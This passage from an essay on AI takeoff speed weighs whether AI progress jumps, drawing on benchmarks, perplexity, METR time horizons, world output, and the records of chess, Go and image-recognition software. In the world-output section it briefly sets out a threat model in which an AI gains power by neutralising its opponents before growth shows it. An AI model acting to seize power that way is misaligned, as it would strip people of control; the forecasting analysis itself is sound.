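AI's abilities also remain uneven in ways a single score hides. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "jagged" for AI that is highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar. Among the physical tests, general capability explains only about half of the agreement between benchmarks. When general capability is factored out, models that are better at spatial reasoning from video tend to be worse at comparing several images.

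These correlations compare whole models, whereas the averaging argument is about surprises. Two skills could be closely correlated over six years of steady progress and still not jump together. The arrival of reasoning models is a better test. Epoch AI found that it broke the trend on three of four measures, a far broader effect than any bridge could have.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, thinks reasoning models made abilities less uniform. On four older tests, one component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among models released after reasoning models arrived. Models good at searching for a solution had begun to separate from those good at recalling facts. However, the first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four. Tests also stop distinguishing between the best models when those models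 score close to the maximum, which can lower the share without any change in the models.

The half-shared case therefore probably describes AI better than either extreme. A jump in one AI skill would probably come with smaller jumps in many others, so forecasters can't rely on averaging to smooth it away, but they shouldn't expect every skill to jump by the full amount.

### Could AGI start at a high level?

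AI Impacts' list of arguments for a jump includes three that depend on what is special about a general or human-level system. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she found none of the arguments on the list very compelling, but that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

One argument is that the historical record leaves out first steps from zero, which can be large. The first roller coaster trivially raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster from nothing to a substantial amount. Similarly, the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. AGI would be an especially new kind of thing, so it might start at a high level on measures that matter a great deal. Some people add that even the most basic AGI may be powerful because a mature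 one would be so powerful, or that AGI can't exist in a poor version at all.

AI Impacts replies, as it does when defending the base rate, that an important new ability would also move some older and broader measure. If nothing broader moves, the new ability can't matter much, which would explain why the known examples of high starts are measures like the width of an aeroplane. The group admits that it may have failed to look properly at very broad measures. Nuclear weapons fit its reply, because their power appeared as a jump in an existing measure, explosive energy per unit of weight. But they also show that the reply rules out little, since it only counts high starts as part of the ordinary base rate, and a few of them are enormous.

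The claim that AGI can't exist in a poor version looks weaker. AI Impacts points out that humans are general intelligences far short of the best possible one, and that they reached their present level without immediately going far beyond it. Language models are a second example. Krakauer describes the early ones as bad at everything and the late ones as good at everything, so a system can cover a wide range of tasks and still perform poorly on all of them at first. Someone who thinks language models aren't general intelligences can reject this example, but then needs some other reason to think AGI will perform well from the start.

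### Uneven skills and the human level

A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be much better than a person at some parts. In the example of self-driving cars and bicycles from earlier in this debate, suppose the share of bicycles that a car's computer fails to notice halves each year, and that it matched human drivers eight years before the computer could handle the rest of driving. When the car first drives alone, it misses 1/2^8, or 1/256, as many bicycles as a person does. That is eight years of progress for the computer, but if human drivers had been getting safer slowly, it could be more than a century of progress in cyclists' safety at the old rate.

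AI Impacts objects that such replacements are common while jumps are rare, and that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. For example, drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts accepts that this doesn't work for every skill, since a driver can't use a computer's quick reactions if the computer steers badly.

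Language models have mostly followed the pattern of navigation. Claude's skill at mathematics was useful before Claude could do everything a mathematician does, because a mathematician could guide the approach and leave much of the proof to the model. The uneven-skills argument is stronger for work that a person and a machine can't divide between them, such as work that must be done faster than a person can follow.

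The other argument is that human level may be a threshold even if nothing special happens to intelligence at that point. People do nearly all skilled work, so a machine slightly worse than they are might earn almost nothing, while one slightly better could take over the work. AI Impacts illustrates this kind of payoff threshold with its imaginary gun, but this version also gives a reason why AI should be more affected than other technologies.

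AI Impacts doubts that there is a single human level for AI to cross. It adds that even when a machine passes a particular worker, the effect need not be sudden unless an employer must choose between them for the whole job. Otherwise the employer can give each task to whichever does it better. The group would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect.

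The width of that range affects how quickly AI overtakes people across tasks. Suppose AI improves by one unit a year, and the levels at which it overtakes people on 100 tasks are spread evenly over ten units. It will overtake them on ten tasks a year for ten years. If all 100 levels lie within half a unit, it will overtake people on every task within six months of overtaking them on the first. AI's ability improves at the same rate in both cases, but the number of tasks on which it beats people rises much faster in the second.

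A strong shared ability would bring the moments when AI overtakes people on different tasks closer together, while jagged abilities would spread them out. The two arguments are in tension, because AI can hardly overtake people on everything at nearly the same time if it is years ahead on some skills when it matches them on the last one. So far AI looks more jagged. Claude did much of the work on Alpöge's proof in the same year that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* described holes in AI's competence. A jump in the number of tasks on which AI beats people therefore seems less likely than a jump in how well some jobs are done once AI takes them over completely.

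### A few insights or many tools

Whether the ability that AI skills share could itself jump depends partly on how many insights it requires. In a debate with Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human level. If so, finding the last one could improve many skills at once. Hanson thought that big insights were rare, and that most tools also need thousands of small ones before they work well.

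In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson again argued that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, because most of the value of tools comes from the more specific ones. He expected intelligence to improve through a great many small changes, as living things and industries do, rather than to reduce to the kind of simple essence that academics like to look for. He doubted that researchers could reproduce an insect's ability to solve all its messy little problems, even with as much computing power as an insect has.

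Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if much of it comes in a few large pieces. Lumpiness affects how soon AGI might arrive as well as how suddenly. If AGI depends on a single discovery, and the average wait for it is 200 years, it has about a one in 200 chance of coming next year. If AGI instead takes thousands of small steps and researchers are only halfway, the chance is far lower. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks much too long, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about lumpiness, because researchers can also take many small steps quickly.

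Hanson's most concrete evidence comes from citations of research papers. If a field owed most of its progress to a few giant discoveries, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. But citation counts, divided by the average for the field and year, have nearly the same distribution in most fields. Most papers get few citations, and the most cited ones account for a fairly small part of the total. Hanson concludes that research progress is not very lumpy, meaning that it does not come mostly from a few large advances, and that AI research should be about the same.

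This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson allowed that fields may differ in more fundamental ways that citations don't pick up. For example, researchers might cite papers according to their rank, so that the best paper of the year gets about the same share whether it is twice or a hundred times as important as the next one. Citations would then be distributed the same way in fields that progress smoothly and fields that progress in jumps. A measure that hardly varies between fields is a poor test of whether one of them is unusual. Citations also measure a paper's influence on other researchers, which may have little to do with how much it improved any machine. Sempere's and AI Impacts' counts of actual jumps are more direct evidence, despite their problems.

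Hanson was willing to call AlphaGo a lump, but he thought it was no lumpier than other advances in the previous 70 years of computing. He said his view could change if he saw more examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

Hanson and Yudkowsky can both cite language models as evidence for their views. The transformer, the design behind these models, handles essays, computer programs and images, and is much closer to Yudkowsky's general method than to a collection of separate tools. In their debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand, as a promising route to AI. Language models have since far surpassed Cyc without needing its database.

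But these models also depend on accumulated human knowledge and very large amounts of computing power, both of which Hanson stressed and Yudkowsky played down. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as clever as a person. Improvements have also often come in small pieces. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

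Yudkowsky may have been roughly right about the number of insights, and Hanson about the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmark discoveries behind language models, made over about 70 years. That is not far from Yudkowsky's ten, though such a list leaves out small improvements by design. Hanson points out that a big insight usually needs many small ones to make it work, and neural networks needed decades of them, along with far more computing power, before they were very useful. For generality to cause a large jump, a new insight would have to improve most skills almost at once, with little of that supporting work left to do. Long chains of reasoning came closer to this than neural networks did, because developers could add them to models that were already strong, but they still put AI less than a year ahead of its trend.

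## On which measure of AI capability should a jump be judged?

OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 are about equally good at predicting text, but o1 scores far higher on a broad index of ability. A researcher who plots only text prediction will find no jump between them. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's newer models improved at predicting text about seven times as fast as earlier ones had, while two broad indexes of ability stayed on their existing trends. When researchers compare AI with ships and explosives, their choice of measure can therefore determine whether they find a jump.

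### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an AI has to complete ten steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the task. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). If its accuracy per step rises to 95 per cent, it completes the task 60 per cent of the time. The table shows a series of models whose accuracy rises by 15 points a year.

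| Year | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% |

By AI Impacts' formula, the fourth model is exactly on trend in accuracy per step. In completed tasks, it is about eight years ahead of a linear trend, because the success rate rose by 49 percentage points in one year after rising by an average of 5.3 points a year over the previous two. It is slightly behind an exponential trend, which predicts an impossible success rate of 113 per cent because success had been rising about tenfold a year. A small test would make the change look even more sudden, since the first model completes about one task in a thousand and would probably score zero on a test of 200 tasks.

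This arithmetic was behind much of the debate on emergent abilities, the name that Jason Wei and colleagues gave in 2022 to abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that abilities often seemed to emerge because of how the tests were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters of the answer were wrong, it improved smoothly with the size of the model. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

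Scoring does not explain every threshold. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even under smoother scoring rules, models do no better than chance on some tests until their average error in predicting text falls below a certain level. OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems when this error reached about 0.76, down from 0.99 for GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Responding to OpenAI's graph, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it.

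A harsh scoring rule is also often the right one. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a traveller whose AI gets nine of the ten steps of a booking right may have no booking. The leap in usefulness is therefore real, even though Schaeffer's result means that someone who tracks the right underlying quantity, and knows how the task depends on it, could predict the leap.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall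 in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He regards the pace at which these predictors improve as the key to understanding AI progress. OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of their training.

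On this measure, progress broke sharply from its trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A full year at the new rate would equal seven years at the old one, putting OpenAI about six years ahead of its earlier trend. That is more than halfway to a moderate discontinuity, though it would come from faster progress across several models rather than from a single jump.

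Cotra and Denain work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers found no matching break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or their own index. In an unfinished research note, they suggest as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Both indexes let models write at length, so a model can score higher on them while its loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of long answers and its recent progress mostly from better prediction, the indexes could rise steadily throughout.

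*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a less dramatic explanation of the break, which is that delayed progress arrived all at once. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anthropic's loss kept falling in those years, and its acceleration in 2026 is less clear than OpenAI's, which is what we would expect if OpenAI's stall made its later progress look faster.

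Measurement error could also explain part of the break. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and may not have corrected for this. The size of the speed-up is uncertain too, since METR's estimates range from four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend.

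Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that perplexity leaves out too much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. His figures for OpenAI's models, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this omission matters. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

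| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The arrival of reasoning models was one of the clearest breaks in AI's recent history, but it hardly shows up in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower on the index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

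Kaplan also objects that developers can move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of manipulation, a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

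Kaplan's third objection is to Pachocki's plan to use perplexity as a shared limit on AI development. He thinks the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This could be a good reason to reject the limit, but it doesn't affect whether perplexity can reveal a jump.

Pachocki himself lists an unknown floor among the problems. Text is never completely predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. A given fall could therefore be a modest advance or most of the progress possible. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 47 per cent of the avoidable error; if it is 0.7, the fall removed 79 per cent.

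### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of jumps because it is useful only for a short time. Ho and colleagues note that a test can't distinguish between models that all score 0 per cent or all score 100 per cent. Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions on many subjects that researchers published in early 2025 after models had come close to the maximum score on an older test. The best model scored 13.4 per cent at first and 44.7 per cent by April 2026. Neither score can be compared with one on the older test, because there is no obvious way to know how much harder the new test is.

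The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The method of Ho and colleagues assumes an S-shaped relation between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With s equal to 1, one more unit of ability raises that model's score by 23 points, but adds only 3 points for a model four units below the difficulty and 1 point for a model four units above it. Models that take both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index can follow progress long after any one test stops being useful.

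The size of a jump on the index depends on this assumed curve. Test scores are good evidence that one model is better than another, but weaker evidence of how much better. A different curve would usually keep the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them. The index also covers only the subjects that its benchmarks test. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and it would like more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

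The date of a jump also depends on whose models are plotted. The index's slope for the best models from any company roughly doubled in 2024, but nostalgebraist (2024) found in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change came from OpenAI, which was leading at the time. Anthropic also sped up once, but its slope didn't roughly double until late 2025.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The graph behind this estimate has a similar problem. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest models of each period. In the last version, the data fit a substantial jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis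 rejects a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope fits the data quite well.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an abstract score. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

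The ten-step example shows how this measure magnifies gains in accuracy near 100 per cent. If every step has the same chance of success, the 50 per cent horizon is the number of steps at which the chance of making no mistakes falls to one half. It is 3.1 steps at 80 per cent accuracy, 13.5 steps at 95 per cent and 69 steps at 99 per cent. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent therefore multiplies the horizon by about five. This is reasonable if long tasks are what matter, but it can make a small gain in reliability look like an enormous gain in ability.

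Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a constant pace would seem to jump as their horizons passed through that range.

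The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that moves every horizon by the same factor can't create a false jump, but the measure would be less reliable if, for example, METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the available data.

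The uncertainty about a single new model can be too large to distinguish a jump from ordinary progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon normally doubles every seven months, the new model was about six months ahead of trend. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the model anywhere from about two months behind trend to nearly two years ahead.

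The interval was so wide because the model could do almost every task in METR's set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had acknowledged in January that few tasks were too hard for the latest models. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and METR often has to guess how long they would take a person because nobody has done them under test conditions.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. This dealt with the shortage of hard tasks but made scoring more difficult, because a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research idea is any good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks. But when METR asked them to design new tests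 of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test suite made of checkable tasks might miss a jump in this kind of judgement, which could matter a great deal for AI research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons from benchmarks are already misleading about ordinary work. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matched models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal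 horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam considers the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible for any model, perhaps because they depend on information it can't get. An 80 per cent horizon is very sensitive to this. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. With a constant chance of error per step, that cuts its horizon to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 19 per cent are impossible, the horizon falls to about an eighteenth, and above 20 per cent the model can't reach 80 per cent at any task length. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of a 33-fold gap. Naam also answers the objections that the index is the wrong basis for the comparison and that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead.

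For judging jumps, the growth of the gap matters more than its size. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, the two would have the same trend and the same jumps, with real work about five doublings behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, a jump on a benchmark will be poor evidence of a jump in the work AI can do. These data cover only four months at one company, though.

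### World output

World output, Christiano's measure of takeoff, avoids these problems because it measures every kind of work on the same scale, in money, and no company can raise it by training its models for a test.

Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. Economic growth and loss of control are both delayed effects of AI's abilities, but loss of control may depend on different abilities and follow them sooner. An AI has to spread through the whole economy to speed up growth, but it may only need to neutralise its opponents to take power. Much of what it did might also involve no payments, and so would not count towards output.

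He supports this with the history of European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still close to the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone who waited for output to accelerate would have reacted only after Europeans had conquered much of the world. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. This one shows that power can shift long before output accelerates, but not that it usually does. After discussing the argument with him, Christiano still expected faster growth to come first, partly because AI products should take much less time to develop than earlier products.

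Output can also jump when the technology doesn't. Christiano has used a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100 per cent of human output. With a little human growth as well, world output had already doubled over those four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

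Now suppose that AI output grows tenfold a year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125 per cent of human output, which takes the total from 112.5 to 225 per cent. Over the previous four years, AI had added only about an eighth to world output. This takeoff is fast, even though AI output stayed on its exponential trend. World output jumps because AI's share of it has grown from negligible to more than half.

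People and AI may produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which would make AI's contribution visible earlier. Christiano expects some of this effect. But he later raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. He considers a truly sudden leap much less likely.

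### Choosing the measure afterwards

Critics of gradualism complain that someone can always find a smooth curve after a surprise. One reader of Astral Codex Ten's essay on Yudkowsky and Christiano conceded that AlphaGo's progress might look continuous on a graph of playing strength inside DeepMind over a few years, but objected that some measure, group or period will always fit a straight line. Gradualists can complain in turn that the choice of measure can create an apparent jump. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced such jumps by changing the scoring rule, and Grace has pointed out that anyone can define as many trends as they like.

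Both complaints are correct. If each model in a series scores higher than the one released before it, replacing the scores with release dates keeps the models in the same order and puts them on a perfectly straight line when plotted against time. Stretching the scale between the third and fourth models can make that step far larger than all the others, again without changing the order. So if only the order of the models is fixed, whether progress looks smooth depends on the choice of scale.

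A smooth curve found afterwards is therefore of little use unless people could have used it to predict the jump. Accuracy per step meets this condition in the ten-step example, because someone who knew the accuracy and the number of steps could have predicted the rise to 60 per cent. Pretraining loss did much worse because, even if it had fallen smoothly to 0.76, nobody knew beforehand that models would begin to resolve open mathematical problems at that value. Similarly, a jumpy curve found afterwards is evidence of a jump that matters only if something people cared about changed along with it.

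A fair test would start with a measure that people were already working hard to improve. Christiano's argument implies smooth progress only for such measures, so a jump in one that few people were trying to improve would not count against it. Perplexity, benchmark scores and success at paid work all qualify. Until recently, hardly anyone was trying to raise AI's share of world output, though companies were trying to raise their own revenue.

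The forecaster also has to choose the measure before seeing the result. The same applies to the scale, which models count, the period that sets the old trend and how large a step counts as a jump, because each can change the answer. OpenAI's loss curve is weak evidence of a jump in 2026, since the company published it that November, after the break. It could be much better evidence about 2027 if OpenAI keeps the same test set and reports every model. The historical record does not meet this standard either, because AI Impacts chose many of its measures after hearing that they might contain a jump.

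Finally, the measure must have a known connection to consequences. This requirement protects against a weakness in the first one, because developers who work on a particular test usually improve their scores on it more than they improve anything else. World output has the closest connection to consequences, but it may respond too late. Perplexity responds earlier, but nobody can tell from a fall of 0.05 what new things a model will be able to do.

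The internal data that Naam used may be the best compromise. Every quarter, a company could publish the length of real tasks its models complete at fixed success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, with a separate count of tasks that no model could have done. It would have to keep the mix of tasks the same, since staff will give harder work to better models, which could hide a jump. If the task length normally doubled every seven months, a release that raised it elevenfold would be about two years ahead of trend. That is still far smaller than any jump in AI Impacts' list, but it would be a jump in work that people were already paying for.

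## Have chess engines, logic solvers and other software improved in jumps?

The rating of the best chess program is a fairer test for jumps than most measures in the historical record, because programmers were trying to raise it long before anyone used it to study them, and a higher rating means a program wins more games. Other kinds of software have similar records. These may be a closer guide to AI than ships and bridges, which have to be physically built, because a programmer who finds a better method can have it running on many computers the next day.

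Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, surveyed logic solvers, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She found that improvement was usually fairly smooth on the scale of years, and that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. On those figures, half to two-thirds of the progress came from faster computers, which need factories, so software depends more on physical production than it appears to. Grace also warned that the areas she studied probably improved faster than most, because people tend to measure and report on problems where progress is quick.

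### Chess

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks at the best program each year from 1984 to 2018, as rated by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, and finds no jump of more than ten years. The association plays programs against one another and rates them on the Elo scale. A program rated d points above its opponent should get this average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

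expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between 1985 and 2007 the best chess program's rating rose by about 50 Elo points a year, enough to score 57 per cent against the previous year's best. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have been a sudden gain of at least 500 points, enough to score about 95 per cent against the previous best program.

The largest departure from the trend was a jump of about 200 points in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the usual pace. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points then, so the hardware probably explains more than half of the jump. The remaining 80 points equal about a year and a half of progress.

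The same event looks much larger over a shorter period. On another rating list, which did not change its hardware in 2008, Grace found that virtually all the software progress since 2006 seemed to have come in one jump. A researcher with only those seven years of data might have concluded that chess programs improve in jumps, although this one is only a small deviation from the straight-line trend over three decades.

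Chess programs improved gradually, taking about half a century to pass through the range of human ability. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, they entered that range by 1957 at the latest, and the best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which seemed sudden to the public, but winning one match does not show that it was the stronger player overall.

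The Swedish record ends before neural networks transformed the strongest chess programs. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, beat the conventional program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, or two years of progress at the old pace. Critics argued that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, so the true lead may have been smaller. Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts modern Stockfish at about 3,653 points, nearly 800 above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever. If human and engine ratings are roughly comparable, which is uncertain, machines have gained about 40 points a year since they drew level with people, which is no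 faster than before.

### Go

Go is the best candidate for a real jump in game-playing software. Researchers can measure progress in Go by the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player places on the board at the start. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though less evenly than chess programs. In a series of matches against strong young players, the handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year but did not fall at all during another three-year period.

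In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, without a handicap. Three years earlier, the program Crazy Stone had needed a four-stone head start to beat Yoshio Ishida, a former champion. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would have matched Ishida in about 2017 and a stronger player such as Lee somewhat later. By this rough calculation, AlphaGo was perhaps two or three years early. Christiano's estimate of ten years was for AlphaZero.

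To explain AlphaGo's success, Yudkowsky stresses its familiar parts and Christiano stresses the sudden rise in effort. Grace's survey, finished before that success, supports Christiano because it shows how small the earlier efforts were. Individuals or pairs had written leading programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups had written most of the others. Closing the gap with more powerful computers alone would have been expensive, because each doubling of computing power added only about 100 Elo points, and the gains shrank as programs got stronger.

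AlphaZero provides something like an experiment, because DeepMind applied one method to both chess and Go. The method produced a lead of about ten years in Go, if Christiano is right, but only about two in chess. Thousands of people had already improved chess programs, so there was less left to find. The smaller lead in chess is what we would expect if neglect caused the jump in Go.

One complication is that a single person, Robert Houdart, wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess program in 2013, so the best chess software did not come from a large organisation either. But Houdart drew heavily on open-source programs and advice from other developers, and said that twenty years earlier he would have had to invent every part himself. The total amount of past work that a developer can use may matter more than the size of any one team. A second complication is that good Go positions are unusually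 hard to describe in hand-written rules, so neural networks could help more in Go than in chess.

Both explanations make a jump less likely in an AI field that already has heavy investment and uses neural networks everywhere, but they don't rule one out in a neglected part of AI research that later turns out to matter. Even if extra spending fully explains AlphaGo, anyone who forecast progress in Go by extending the earlier trend would still have been surprised.

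### Image recognition

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, surprised its field at least as much as AlphaGo did. In an email that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote that the whole field was stunned when AlexNet got 15 per cent of images wrong and everyone else got 25 per cent wrong. Yet AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of trend.

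That result is almost no evidence of smooth progress, because the trend consisted of two earlier contests. The winners' error rates were 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet's improvement of about 10.5 points equalled 4.4 years of progress at that rate, which put it roughly 3.4 years ahead. Even a perfect program would have improved by only 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress, a discontinuity of 9.75 years. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which don't cap the possible improvement, but these calculations still depend on a single year of earlier progress.

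LeCun attributed AlexNet's victory to an old kind of network, a very efficient program for running it on graphics chips and eight months of trying out tricks. For both AlexNet and AlphaGo, developers combined mostly familiar methods with far more computation than their rivals had used, and the results improved suddenly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that later gains in efficiency let developers match AlexNet with 44 times less computation by 2019.

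### Logic and optimisation solvers

Games and image contests each test one skill, whereas a logic solver has to deal with many kinds of problem. A SAT solver takes a formula made of statements that can be true or false, and looks for a combination of true and false values that makes the whole formula true. Engineers use these programs for tasks such as checking computer chip designs.

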